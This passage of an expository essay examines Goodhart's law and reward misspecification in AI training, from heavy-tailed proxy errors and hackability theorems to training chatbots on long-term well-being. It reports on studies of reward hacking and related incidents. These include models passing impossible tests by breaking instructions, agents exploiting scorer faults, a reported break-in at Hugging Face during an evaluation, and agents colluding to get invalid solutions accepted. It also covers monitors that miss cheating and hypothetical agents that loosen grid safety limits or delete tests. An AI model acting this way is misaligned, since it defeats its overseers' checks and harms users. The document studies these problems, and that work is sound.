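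In practice, a measure's errors often aren't independent of quality. For example, flattery can raise an answer's score while making the answer worse. If the phrase in the table also lowered an answer's quality by three points and still raised its score enough to pass every threshold, the average quality would end up near −3 instead of 0.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that there is no limit to how bad this can get. They construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of G, so the measure looks equally trustworthy everywhere. But extreme errors are slightly more common where G is lower, so selecting hard enough on M drives the average G towards minus infinity. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses another case in which the error and the goal are dependent, this time with a heavy-tailed error and a goal that can't fall below zero.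 Selection then drives the goal to zero, and does so faster when the tail of the error is somewhat lighter.

Dependence between error and quality can do damage even when the errors are light-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example where quality follows a standard bell curve. The measure is exact except for middling answers, those with quality between −1 and 1, where its error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. A score of 10 is far more likely to come from a middling answer with a lucky error than from an answer of quality 10, so middling answers come to dominate the top scores. The paper gives 0 as the limit of average quality as selection gets stronger. The limit should be 1, because answers at the upper end of the middling range need the least luck, but with either limit, extra selection stops producing excellent answers.

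### What heavy tails would do to a chatbot

RLHF doesn't just choose among finished answers. It changes how likely a model is to produce each one, and the usual penalty for drift is based on a measure called KL divergence. If the starting model gives answer x with probability Q(x) and the trained model gives it with probability P(x), then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average reward with as little drift from the starting model, measured by KL divergence, as you like. For example, suppose the starting model has an average reward of 0, and the chance that an answer scores above t is 1/t³. A trained model could give answers that score above 1,000 in 1% of cases and otherwise behave as before. Its average reward would rise by about 15, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15. If it instead gave answers that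 score above a million once in every 100,000 cases, its average reward would rise by about the same amount, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003.

Almost every answer in the second model is the same as before, so true quality hardly changes even though the reward has risen a lot. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, which is a strong term for a model about as good as it was before training. They also note that not all high-scoring models are like this, so actual training might not produce one. However, they prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit, as long as quality has no upper limit.

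To see which case applies in practice, the researchers measured the rewards that two open reward models gave to many texts. When a chatbot had written the texts, the rewards from the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, looked roughly like a bell curve. The results for random strings of text were less clear. The researchers also searched for strings that Starling would score unusually highly. The best one scored about 2.2, compared with a baseline of 0.3, but the chatbot was extremely unlikely to write it. Producing it in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points.

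This is good evidence that these two reward models didn't have the worst kind of error, but much weaker evidence about other models. Both models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, and the search covered a tiny fraction of more than 10^2000 possible strings. Developers could prevent the problem by capping the reward, but a cap can distort the objective. Under a cap, a system that trades shares would have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

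*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that training against small reward models eventually lowered true quality, which shouldn't happen if errors are both light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent, though they can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the ones they tested. If the errors aren't independent, measuring the tails won't be enough to show that a reward model is safe. Developers would also have to check whether the answers it overrates are worse than the rest.

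### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky described the problem of selecting on error before these theorems, under the name "Goodhart's Curse". According to Arbital, a powerful system that optimises a proxy will in effect search for cases where the proxy exceeds the true value, even if the proxy is right on average.

The idea builds on the winner's curse in auctions. Suppose an item is worth $10 and everyone bids their own estimate of its value, which is typically off by $2. The highest bid will average about $13 with ten bidders and about $16.50 with a thousand. The bidders are equally accurate in both cases, but a larger group is more likely to include someone who overestimates the value by a lot. In the same way, a system that considers more options will usually find one with a larger error.

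Yudkowsky concludes that a mistake too small to matter in a weak AI system could become decisive in a strong one. He seems right about how errors grow, but a larger error isn't always more harmful. In the auction, the winner overpays, but the item is worth $10 whoever wins it. The true outcome gets worse only if the options with the largest errors also tend to be bad.

The standard remedy is to distrust very high estimates, especially those from noisy sources. But according to Arbital, this requires an accurate estimate of how noisy each source is, and a system that searches widely enough will also find the options whose noise it has underestimated. Arbital acknowledges that nobody had yet convincingly explained when the curse applies. The results on tails and dependence provide part of the answer.

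### Could the error run in our favour?

If a proxy can diverge from the true objective, it isn't obvious why the divergence should be bad for us. *The reverse Goodhart problem*, a post on an online forum, makes this objection precise. Let U be the proxy and V the true objective, and suppose they agree in ordinary circumstances but V falls when a system maximises U. Now define another objective:

V′ = 2U − V

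V′ also agrees with U in ordinary circumstances. But if extreme pressure raises U to 10 while V drops to 4, V′ will be 16, which is better than expected for anyone whose true objective was V′. So for every case in which a proxy disappoints, there is a corresponding case in which the same proxy does better than expected. The post also gives a more natural example, in which someone who cares about average welfare uses the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy.

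Several commenters on the post object that V′ is contrived. One compares it to drawing the bullseye around the bullet hole after the shot. People choose a proxy because they can't measure their goal, whereas V′ is built out of the proxy itself. Another argues that a past correlation alone is no reason to expect the correlation to continue in extreme conditions. GDP and "twice GDP minus human flourishing" will stay correlated because GDP is part of both, but nothing similar connects GDP to human flourishing. A third commenter doubts the welfare example, because devoting the last 10% of effort to the worst-off person would probably lower the average.

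The post argues that V and V′ are about equally hard to define, so if we expect V to be the normal case, we must know something about human values that explains why. I think this is correct, and the omitted-goods model supplies much of the explanation.

People care about many things that compete for the same time and money, and most of those things bring diminishing returns. The tenth hour of conversation in a day is worth less than the first.

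The same proxy can do well where returns increase instead. Suppose the true value in Neth's example were x² + y, where x is happiness. The world at (3, 3) would then start with a value of 12, and maximising happiness alone would raise it to about 18. A person training for an Olympic final may be in a similar position for a few years, since being nearly fast enough to qualify is worth much less than qualifying. In Karwowski and colleagues' simulations, true reward rose and then fell in only about a fifth of cases, which also suggests that decline depends on the combination of goal, proxy and world.

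## Can any objective fixed in advance be safe to maximise?

Since decline depends on the combination of goal, proxy and world, a developer might look for a proxy that can't produce a decline. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when such a proxy exists. They assumed nothing about the path training takes, because reinforcement learning can change behaviour suddenly, and asked only whether any change that raises the proxy could also lower the true objective.

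### Unhackable proxies

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Let J_true(π) be the total true reward that a policy π earns on average, and J_proxy(π) the total proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if the system has two policies available, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy is unhackable if the system can never switch from one policy to another that scores higher on the proxy but does worse on the true objective.

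Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values the three rooms equally. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, the score is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms. If it earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the score is unhackable. Some plans then tie, such as cleaning only the kitchen and cleaning nothing, but no plan cleans fewer rooms than a plan with a lower score.

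Giving each room one point also works if the owner values them at 1, 1.5 and 2. It fails if the values are 1, 1.5 and 3, because the third room is worth more than the other two together. So the developer needs to know the owner's values fairly well just to tell whether a simplified score is safe.

The two-room score also becomes hackable once the robot can vary how often it cleans each room. If it cleans the attic on five days in ten and the kitchen every day, it earns an average of 0.5 points a day and the owner gets 1.5 clean rooms a day. If it switches to cleaning the attic on six days in ten and never cleans the kitchen, its score rises to 0.6 points a day, but the owner gets only 0.6 clean rooms a day.

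Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include an open set, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies exactly as the true objective does or give them all the same score. An open set is roughly some policy together with every slight adjustment to its probabilities. The result still holds for only the policies that score close to the maximum, because they also include an open set. It also holds for only the policies that are nearly free of randomness.

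The reason is that total reward is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy does so, with later steps counting for less. Unless the proxy and the true objective weight these frequencies in effectively the same way, some small change in them will raise one total and lower the other. The robot made such a change when it gave up the kitchen for a little more of the attic.

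The outlook is better when a system can choose only from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that an unhackable proxy then exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true objective. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to their theorem, adding the condition that the policies' frequencies F must not all lie on a single line. This excludes a list of only two policies, A and B, whose frequencies always lie on a line. If A is truly better, a proxy that ranks A first is equivalent to the true objective, one that ranks B first is hackable, and one that ties them is constant, and so useless.

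With three policies that are not on a line, a useful imperfect proxy exists. The proof gradually changes the true objective into its opposite and stops at the first tie. At that point, the changed objective has lost a distinction between policies but hasn't reversed any. Because the policies are not on a line, the change can follow a route on which they don't all tie at once.

A service that sends one of five approved health reminders could therefore have a safe, imperfect score. But the theorem only guarantees that such a score exists. To find it, the developer would need to know a lot about how the five reminders truly rank, and a developer who knew the full ranking wouldn't need a proxy. Chatbots are also much closer to the open-set case, because training adjusts their word probabilities by tiny amounts.

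### How much does hackability matter?

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts any reversal, however small, including those that training would never find. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes could in theory solve climate change while washing the dishes badly, and switching from that policy to one that only washes them better would count as a reversal. But there is no need to worry that the robot will discover the first policy and then make that switch.

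A hackable proxy also won't necessarily be hacked. The theorem implies that any proxy in Karwowski and colleagues' simulations that ranked policies differently from the true reward was hackable, but the true reward didn't decline in most of their experiments.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore proposes judging a proxy against a threshold. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a version in which a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if maximising it earns less true reward than some reference policy would. By this rule, the attic-only robot's proxy is hackable if the reference policy is a cleaner who does two rooms, but not if it is an owner who never cleans.

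This rule is close to the standard of *no net harm*, whereas strict unhackability is closer to *no divergence*. The theorem for open sets rules out useful imperfect proxies only under the strict definition, so it doesn't show that maximising an imperfect proxy must leave people worse off.

The result from Skalse and colleagues undermines the plan of giving each system a narrow task and ignoring human values. A reward for delivering parcels is also a proxy for everything else people care about, such as pedestrian safety, and will be hackable when judged by those broader values. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

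### How much information would a safe objective need?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a developer must convey about people's preferences to avoid disaster, rather than whether a proxy ranks every policy correctly. They study what they call consequentialist objectives, which reward outcomes regardless of how the system produces them. A developer can use one to reward a system for finding a cure for cancer that nobody knows how to find, which isn't possible by training the system to imitate people. But the system may then use methods nobody anticipated.

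Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. A capable agent could reduce outages by loosening these limits, which would make a catastrophic blackout more likely. The developer could forbid this once someone had thought of it, but a highly capable agent would have too many other options to list.

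Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value, V₀, is the highest average value a policy can achieve without information about the world or people's preferences. An untrained humanoid robot has such a policy, and it would probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value, V̄, is the value that results when an extremely capable system maximises a goal containing no information about what people want. Such a system might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal, so the paper takes V̄ to be close to zero and V₀ to be much higher. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold, V†, between V̄ and V₀.

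The main theorem gives a minimum for I, the number of bits of information that the proxy must carry about the true reward to keep average performance at or above the threshold:

I ≥ D(V† ‖ q) / p

Here q is V̄ plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that the arbitrary goal produces. D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses with those chances of heads:

D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

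The other term, p, is the probability that a highly capable system could produce one exact outcome if it tried, taking whichever outcome is easiest to reach. This probability is averaged over the worlds the system might face. Dividing by p makes the requirement large because the developer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. If each safe outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the developer has to identify about a billion of them to expect one to be attainable.

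Suppose V† is 0.5, q is 0.01 and p is one in a billion. The KL factor is then about 2.3 bits, so the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits, or 0.29 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. Making q smaller increases the requirement slowly:

| q | KL factor (bits) | Minimum information at p = one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 0.29 GB |
| One in a million | 9.0 | 1.1 GB |
| 10^−100 | 165 | 21 GB |

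Marklund and colleagues nevertheless call the requirement prohibitive. They reason that an outcome is a complete record of everything the agent will observe, so specifying one might take terabytes of data, and the developer would have to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

But the KL factor depends on q, the probability that an arbitrary goal leads to a safe outcome, not on the length of a record. If one record in a hundred is safe, pointing to a safe one takes fewer than seven bits, however long the records are. For the factor to reach a terabyte with the threshold at 0.5, q would have to be about 2^(−16 trillion). It might be that small if arbitrary goals are like arbitrary arrangements of atoms, almost none of which contain living people. The paper assumes that safe outcomes are very rare but doesn't estimate how rare, so the theorem alone doesn't establish that the requirement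 is prohibitive.

The bound is a minimum, so a safe objective could require much more information. Even 2.3 billion bits would be slow to collect by the usual method, in which raters choose between two answers. Each choice conveys at most one bit, so a thousand raters making 500 choices a day would need nearly 13 years.

### Learning about many outcomes at once

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, a system that learns that a blackout on Tuesday would be bad can infer nothing about a blackout on Wednesday. People generalise from one case to another all the time, and machine learning depends on generalising too.

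Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, but the rewards of different groups are still independent. The bound has the same form, except that p is now the chance of reaching some outcome in the group that is easiest to reach. They argue that this chance may be no larger than before, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together.

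That is the most pessimistic case. Suppose one group contains ten billion records of a year in which the grid runs safely, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is over 99.99%, so p is nearly 1 and the minimum drops from 2.3 billion bits to about 2.3. Real outcomes lie between these two cases, because a storm in March rules out every record with a calm March, but a competent operator can still run the grid safely. The paper leaves other forms of generalisation to future work, although the size of the requirement depends heavily on them.

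### A little pressure can help

The same model also gives a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. The system starts from a random choice among the policies that look best to someone with no information. Training then shifts it towards higher proxy scores, with a penalty for moving away from that starting point. If the policies that looked equally good might actually differ in how good they are, a proxy can carry arbitrarily little information and still do better than V₀, for some choice of proxy and level of pressure.

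In a hypothetical case, a million policies look equally good beforehand. Half are worth 1, one is disastrous and worth −1, and the rest are worth 0. The proxy scores every policy correctly except the disastrous one, which it scores 10. Training multiplies each policy's probability by e^(λ × score), where λ is the optimisation pressure, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

With no pressure, the average value is 0.50. At λ = 1 it rises to 0.71, because the good policies are more likely and the disastrous one is still rare. At λ = 1.3 the gain is almost gone, and at λ = 2 the average is −0.98. The proxy is wrong about only one policy in a million, but under enough pressure the system chooses that policy nearly every time.

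The theorem doesn't identify the right pressure or guarantee that the gain will be large. It also assumes that the developer fixes the proxy before the system learns about its environment. It therefore applies directly to objectives fixed in advance, but not to systems that keep asking people what they want.

### Errors that training adds

Even if the objective were perfect, the system wouldn't pursue it exactly, because of the limits on capacity, data and training that Maier and colleagues describe. None of the resulting errors can be negative, so they can't cancel each other out.

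This rules out an exact objective but not a safe one. To argue that the error leads to harm, Maier and colleagues treat it as another gap between proxy and goal, and point out that strong optimisation stays useful when the gap has thinner tails than the goal. Nobody can measure those tails for human preferences, and Maier and colleagues conclude that the harmful case is a plausible default. But not knowing how the errors are distributed isn't evidence that their tails are heavy. The reason the paper gives for expecting heavy tails is that the gap can grow in any of the many respects the proxy leaves unconstrained, which is mostly a problem of writing the wrong objective.

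Some training error can even help when the objective is flawed, because the system may behave better if it hasn't fully learned that objective. Stopping training early adds to the error, but Maier and colleagues also recommend it as a way to limit the damage from a flawed objective.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* puts numbers on a related error. Suppose a system has the correct objective but plans with a slightly wrong picture of how the world works. Let δ be the largest error in its predictions for a single step, measured by how much probability it puts on the wrong next situation, and let h be roughly how many steps ahead it plans. If each step can earn between 0 and 1, the system can misjudge a plan's total value by at most

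B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

If δ is one in 10,000, that is 0.009 out of a possible 10 over ten steps, 0.98 out of 100 over a hundred steps, and 91 out of 1,000, or about 9%, over a thousand. Small errors may therefore be harmless when a system chooses someone's next exercise but serious when it plans the next decade of their life.

### Don't current models already understand us?

The arithmetic about bits may seem irrelevant because nobody starts with an empty system. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, including novels, complaints and advice columns. In 2004, Yudkowsky argued that a machine wouldn't use common sense to fill in values its programmers had left off a list, but a current chatbot can easily explain why a grid operator shouldn't loosen safety limits to reduce outages. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge such disagreement and cite a 2024 talk in which the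 computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against the idea of "dumb superintelligence", which she called a myth in the title.

This is a serious reply to the argument from information. The bound sets a minimum on the information the proxy must carry, but the developer doesn't have to write it all down. If English text carries about one bit per character, a common rough estimate, 2.3 billion bits is the content of about 5,000 novels, a tiny part of what a large model is trained on. Only some of the text in those novels would concern what people value, but the model has much more text to learn from. A developer might need only a few words, such as "do what the user would want", to make use of what the model has learned.

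There is good evidence that adding a few words to an AI model's prompt can make it cheat less. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so models could pass only by violating those instructions. On one set of short programming problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed as much as 92% of the time with a loose prompt. When the prompt told it to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, the rate fell to 1%.

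Clearer wording helped much less on a harder set of tasks built from faults in real software, where a similar change in the instructions reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting GPT-5 flag the task for a human and quit cut the rate to 9%, but the same option had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

Some of this behaviour could be honest confusion, since a programmer told both to follow a specification and to pass the tests might reasonably guess that the tests mattered more. That is a good reason to discount the 92%, but the 54% came from models strictly instructed to put the specification first.

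METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes behaviour that is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, found models from several developers exploiting faults in its scoring to get impossibly high results. METR had tested the instructions on people and AI agents to make sure they were clear. When asked, the models showed that they knew their behaviour wasn't what users intended, and they disavowed cheating. This supports the premise that models understand people's intentions, but also shows that they don't always act on that understanding.

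The problem has continued with newer systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal answers. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation reports that agents also coordinated for days on getting the scorer to accept invalid solutions.

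This evidence shows that a model can know what people want without that knowledge changing its behaviour. Training rewards what a model does, so if exploiting a test earns the reward, it does so whether or not the model knows the developer would disapprove. The evidence doesn't show how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because Zhong and colleagues deliberately set tasks that couldn't be passed honestly, and the Hugging Face attack was one extreme incident. More capable models generally cheated more on the impossible tasks, but the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one, so the problem doesn't have to grow with ability.

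Developers could put that knowledge into the reward by having a second model judge whether the user would approve. The judge's verdict would be the proxy, and training would favour whatever the judge wrongly approved. Zhong and colleagues tested AI monitors on known cases of cheating. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of cases on the short problems, but only 42% to 65% on the set built from real software. Using monitors like these as the reward would stop many of the exploits but reinforce those the monitors missed.

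Cheating is also unusually easy to detect in programming. Zhong and colleagues could count the cheats because they had designed tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. Nobody can design a conversation about a failing marriage in which only bad advice would get a thumbs-up.

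## Can a system be trained on long-term well-being or wisdom instead?

Nobody can tell on the spot whether advice about a failing marriage was good, but people often know a year later. Anderson and colleagues therefore propose judging a chatbot by what happens after the conversation. They want AI providers to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that is trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. The ordinary chatbot could still learn from immediate approval, which Anderson and colleagues consider reasonable for tasks like summarising a document or writing code, where users can quickly judge the result.

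Users would also choose a role for the chatbot. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. If the man who walked out of his sister's wedding wanted to send her an angry text, a concierge would draft it, while a coach might ask what he hoped it would achieve. Whenever the chatbot disagreed, it would have to give a brief reason based on the user's goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it.

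### One user, three ways of training

Suppose a woman is seeing a man who often takes days to answer her messages. Every few nights she asks a chatbot whether he is still interested, and it tells her that he's probably busy and she shouldn't overthink it. Anderson and colleagues use a case like this because no single reply is wrong. He may well be busy, but after two months of these replies she may have put off a question she needed to face, and ratings of the individual replies won't reflect that.

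The easiest alternative is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being. A judge could check whether the reply helps the user live with uncertainty, invites her to consider other points of view, and comforts her without endorsing her interpretation. "I can't tell from here, and it's hard not knowing" would score better than "he's just busy". The company could score the reply the same night. But someone would first have to show that replies with these features leave people better off. Training on these scores might also produce a chatbot that ends every message by asking how the other person might see it, even when the question doesn't help.

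A more expensive method is to train a second model to predict, from the conversation so far, how things will turn out for the user. Perhaps past users who asked for reassurance five times in a fortnight usually said later that they had wasted months. The predicted outcome would then worsen when she asked for the fifth time, and the chatbot would get a bad score that night instead of two months later. However, people who keep asking whether someone likes them may be in worse relationships to begin with, so the predictor could learn to recognise unhappy users instead of bad replies.

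*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chatbot in commercial use, describes a similar problem with models that predict whether users will give a thumbs-up. The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied by activity, for instance between romantic role-play and image generation, so the models could score a conversation by its type and ignore the quality of the answers. They also gave too much weight to how pleased the user already seemed. The developers concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct training reward and used them only to help rank candidate answers.

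The most demanding method compares users' whole histories with the chatbot. The company would wait until users could say how things had turned out, then train the chatbot towards conversations that ended in greater clarity and away from those that ended in "I wish I'd seen it sooner". Nobody would have to decide which reply made the difference. But the company would need reports from many users months later, and each report would provide very little information.

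### Learning from a late reward

Suppose the woman has received 400 replies by the end of the two months and rates her clarity about the relationship 2 out of 10. Training should make the replies that contributed to the low rating less likely, but the rating doesn't show which ones did, and a friend's blunt remark may have affected her rating more than any of them. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

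Averaging over many users reduces the noise, but slowly. Suppose a more candid style raises the share of users with no regrets from 50% to 55%. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting this, a company would need outcomes from about 1,600 users of each style, and that would test only one difference in style.

A technique called potential-based shaping brings part of the reward forward. Let Φ(s) be the predicted final rating at point s in the history. Each time the history moves from s to s′, the chatbot receives an extra reward

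F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ sets how much later rewards count. For simplicity, take γ = 1 and set Φ to zero once the history is over. If the prediction starts at 5, falls to 4 and then 3, and she finally reports 2, the rewards are −1, −1 and 2 − 3 = −1. They add up to −3, which is her final rating minus the starting prediction. Since nothing the chatbot does can change the starting prediction, the shaped rewards favour the same behaviour as the final ratings alone.

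This works even if the predictor is wrong. If soothing replies wrongly raise its prediction from 5 to 6 and then to 7, the rewards are +1, +1 and 2 − 7 = −5, which again add up to −3. But the correction depends on her reporting the 2. If the company never asks her and treats the last prediction as the outcome, the total is +2, and training reinforces the soothing replies.

Anderson and colleagues point out that shaping doesn't help with choosing the goal either. If the company asks users how satisfied they are with the chatbot rather than how clearly they see the relationship, shaping will only help the company train for satisfaction more efficiently.

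### Training with hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained chatbots on ratings given after the outcome was known. In its main task, a customer needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see which of three products have it. The customer's true benefit is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product without the feature. If she buys a product with the feature, her benefit is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by what she paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scores 0.8.

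Language models played the customers during training. When they rated the chatbot right after the conversation, their ratings rose as training went on, but true benefit fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. In the hindsight version, a model simulated the purchase and revealed whether the product met the customer's requirement before asking for a rating. With this change, both ratings and true benefit rose.

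Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared only the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between a chatbot that misled its customers and one that helped them.

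Hindsight works here because the chatbot can raise a customer's hopes but can't change the simulated television. Liang and colleagues show that the simulator can be inaccurate as long as its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said. A television's resolution depends only on which set the customer buys. But the woman's conversations with the chatbot are part of what happens to her, because they affect her mood, expectations and beliefs about the man. The simulator would have to include these conversations to capture much of the effect the company wants to measure, but they could then distort its results.

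The method also misses some bad shopping advice. People in the experiment who bought nothing received no further information, so they couldn't later mark down a chatbot for talking them out of a suitable television.

*Learning through Discernment* (2026) suggests learning from what people do later, such as returning a product, cancelling a booking or repeating a request. Politeness doesn't distort these actions as it can distort ratings, but the paper leaves open whether the approach would work over long periods. It would also be harder to apply to personal advice, because the woman leaving the man could be either the best or the worst result of the chatbot's advice.

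### Teaching a chatbot when to disagree

The four researchers who proposed the well-being mode have also tried training on judgments of individual replies, in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026). They collected 1,280 requests for advice from Reddit. Three leading models from late 2025 gave supportive reassurance at least 91% of the time. Of the human replies that Reddit users had favoured, 46% did so, and the others included challenges and practical instructions.

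Training a small open model to copy the human replies made its advice more varied but also harsher. Where the human reply had challenged someone constructively, 57% to 68% of the model's replies were harsh and offered no way forward. In the best of 13 training methods, the model wrote its own advice, learned from the versions closest in approach to the human reply, and was then trained further on another AI model's ratings of quality.

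Kumar and colleagues asked 159 people with experience of giving advice to compare the retrained model's advice with the original's. They ranked the retrained model higher 56% of the time on how much they expected its advice to help in the longer term, which is a small gain, but only about half the time on what the person would want to hear now. They also rated its advice as more harmful, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, whereas the AI judges had predicted less harm.

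A separate test showed how much an AI judge's scores can overstate an improvement. One judge picked the best of 64 replies, and a second judge scored the same choices. The improvement in quality was only 56% as large by the second judge's scores as by the first's, and the improvement in matching the human approach was only 28% as large. The gap widened as the number of replies to choose from grew, as one would expect if the first judge was partly picking replies it had overrated.

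Lack of information doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. A simple classifier reading the original model's internal activity could identify 75% of the situations that called for a constructive challenge, but the model offered one in only 5% of them.

### Scoring flourishing and wisdom

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader case for aiming at human flourishing. It compares current AI safety research to twentieth-century psychology, which learned a great deal about mental illness but couldn't define a good life by studying illness alone. The paper suggests that a system aimed at flourishing might avoid flattery and similar faults without developers having to fix each one separately. It relies partly on evidence that positive psychology reduces psychiatric symptoms in people, but this tells us little about how language models generalise.

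They describe flourishing as including health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships, and say its ingredients vary between cultures. They reject treating it as a single quantity to maximise. Using several measures reduces the danger of omitting something important, but a developer who trains on several scores still has to decide how much of one to give up for another.

Johnson and colleagues propose training AI systems in wise ways of reasoning instead of a fixed set of values, partly because today's values may be mistaken. One of their examples is a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because the colleague knows the patient's history better. They suggest first training a model to recognise when a situation calls for this kind of humility, then to act accordingly.

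To measure progress, Johnson and colleagues would give models new versions of the dilemmas psychologists use to study wise reasoning, and have people or other models grade the answers against set criteria. This would measure how wise the reasoning looks to a grader. They acknowledge that an answer can please a judge for the wrong reasons, and that no benchmark can replace experience in the real world. They also ask whether people who let a wise machine reflect for them might become less wise themselves, which a benchmark of the machine's reasoning wouldn't detect.

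Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, proposes making wisdom a separate layer that examines an objective before the system pursues it. The layer would check how far ahead the objective counts consequences, whose interests it includes, and what damage would be irreversible. Chang's example is a coding agent that "cleans up" a software project by deleting its tests. These checks are worth making for any objective, but the layer would need its own criteria for them, and those criteria could be wrong too. Chang leaves experiments to later work.

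*Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored better on AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models respond safely to hazardous requests, when prompted to reflect on Buddhist-inspired principles such as mindfulness and boundless care. The improvement is useful, but it doesn't show that the model became wiser or that anyone flourished. Likewise, the emotional validation score of Kumar and colleagues' best model on the ELEPHANT sycophancy benchmark fell from 4.36 to 3.57 on a five-point scale. That score describes the model's replies, not what happened to the people who asked for advice.

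Anderson and colleagues recommend following up with users through established questionnaires, including the Satisfaction With Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler. The questions are at least about the user's life, but a chatbot could raise both scores without improving that life.

### What OpenAI says it optimises for

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes the company's aims in terms similar to those of Anderson and colleagues. OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also promises better measures of long-term usefulness. It says that if someone asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through rather than decide for them.

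However, OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats this as a sign of usefulness. The woman who comes back every few nights for reassurance would count as a success on this measure, even though she might come back less often if the chatbot helped her settle the question.

Outsiders can check part of this by asking ChatGPT about a boyfriend, but they can't tell how much return visits affect training or the choice of which version to release, because the statement gives no weights or results. Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose what each mode optimises for and to repeat the same well-being tests after every major update. Disclosure would make broken promises easier to spot, but outsiders would also need the underlying data to verify the claims.

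### Who decides what is good for the user?

A chatbot that puts a user's future well-being ahead of her present comfort needs some view of what her future should be like. *Positive Alignment*, by Laukkonen and colleagues, distinguishes guidance that a user has authorised, to bring her actions into line with her own deeper goals, from goals that someone else imposes on her. Anderson and colleagues rely on the same distinction, so their mode is optional and users can overrule it. They concede that defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people.

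This answers the charge of paternalism well, but it limits what the mode can achieve. The woman might choose a coach on Monday and switch back to a concierge at midnight on Friday, when she most wants to hear that the man is busy. Chang discusses Odysseus, who had himself bound before he heard the Sirens, as a case where refusing someone's later request protects their agency. A chatbot could similarly let users decide in advance which requests it should refuse. But a user who has learned something new since Monday may have a good reason to change her mind, and the chatbot would have to distinguish that from a momentary wish for reassurance.

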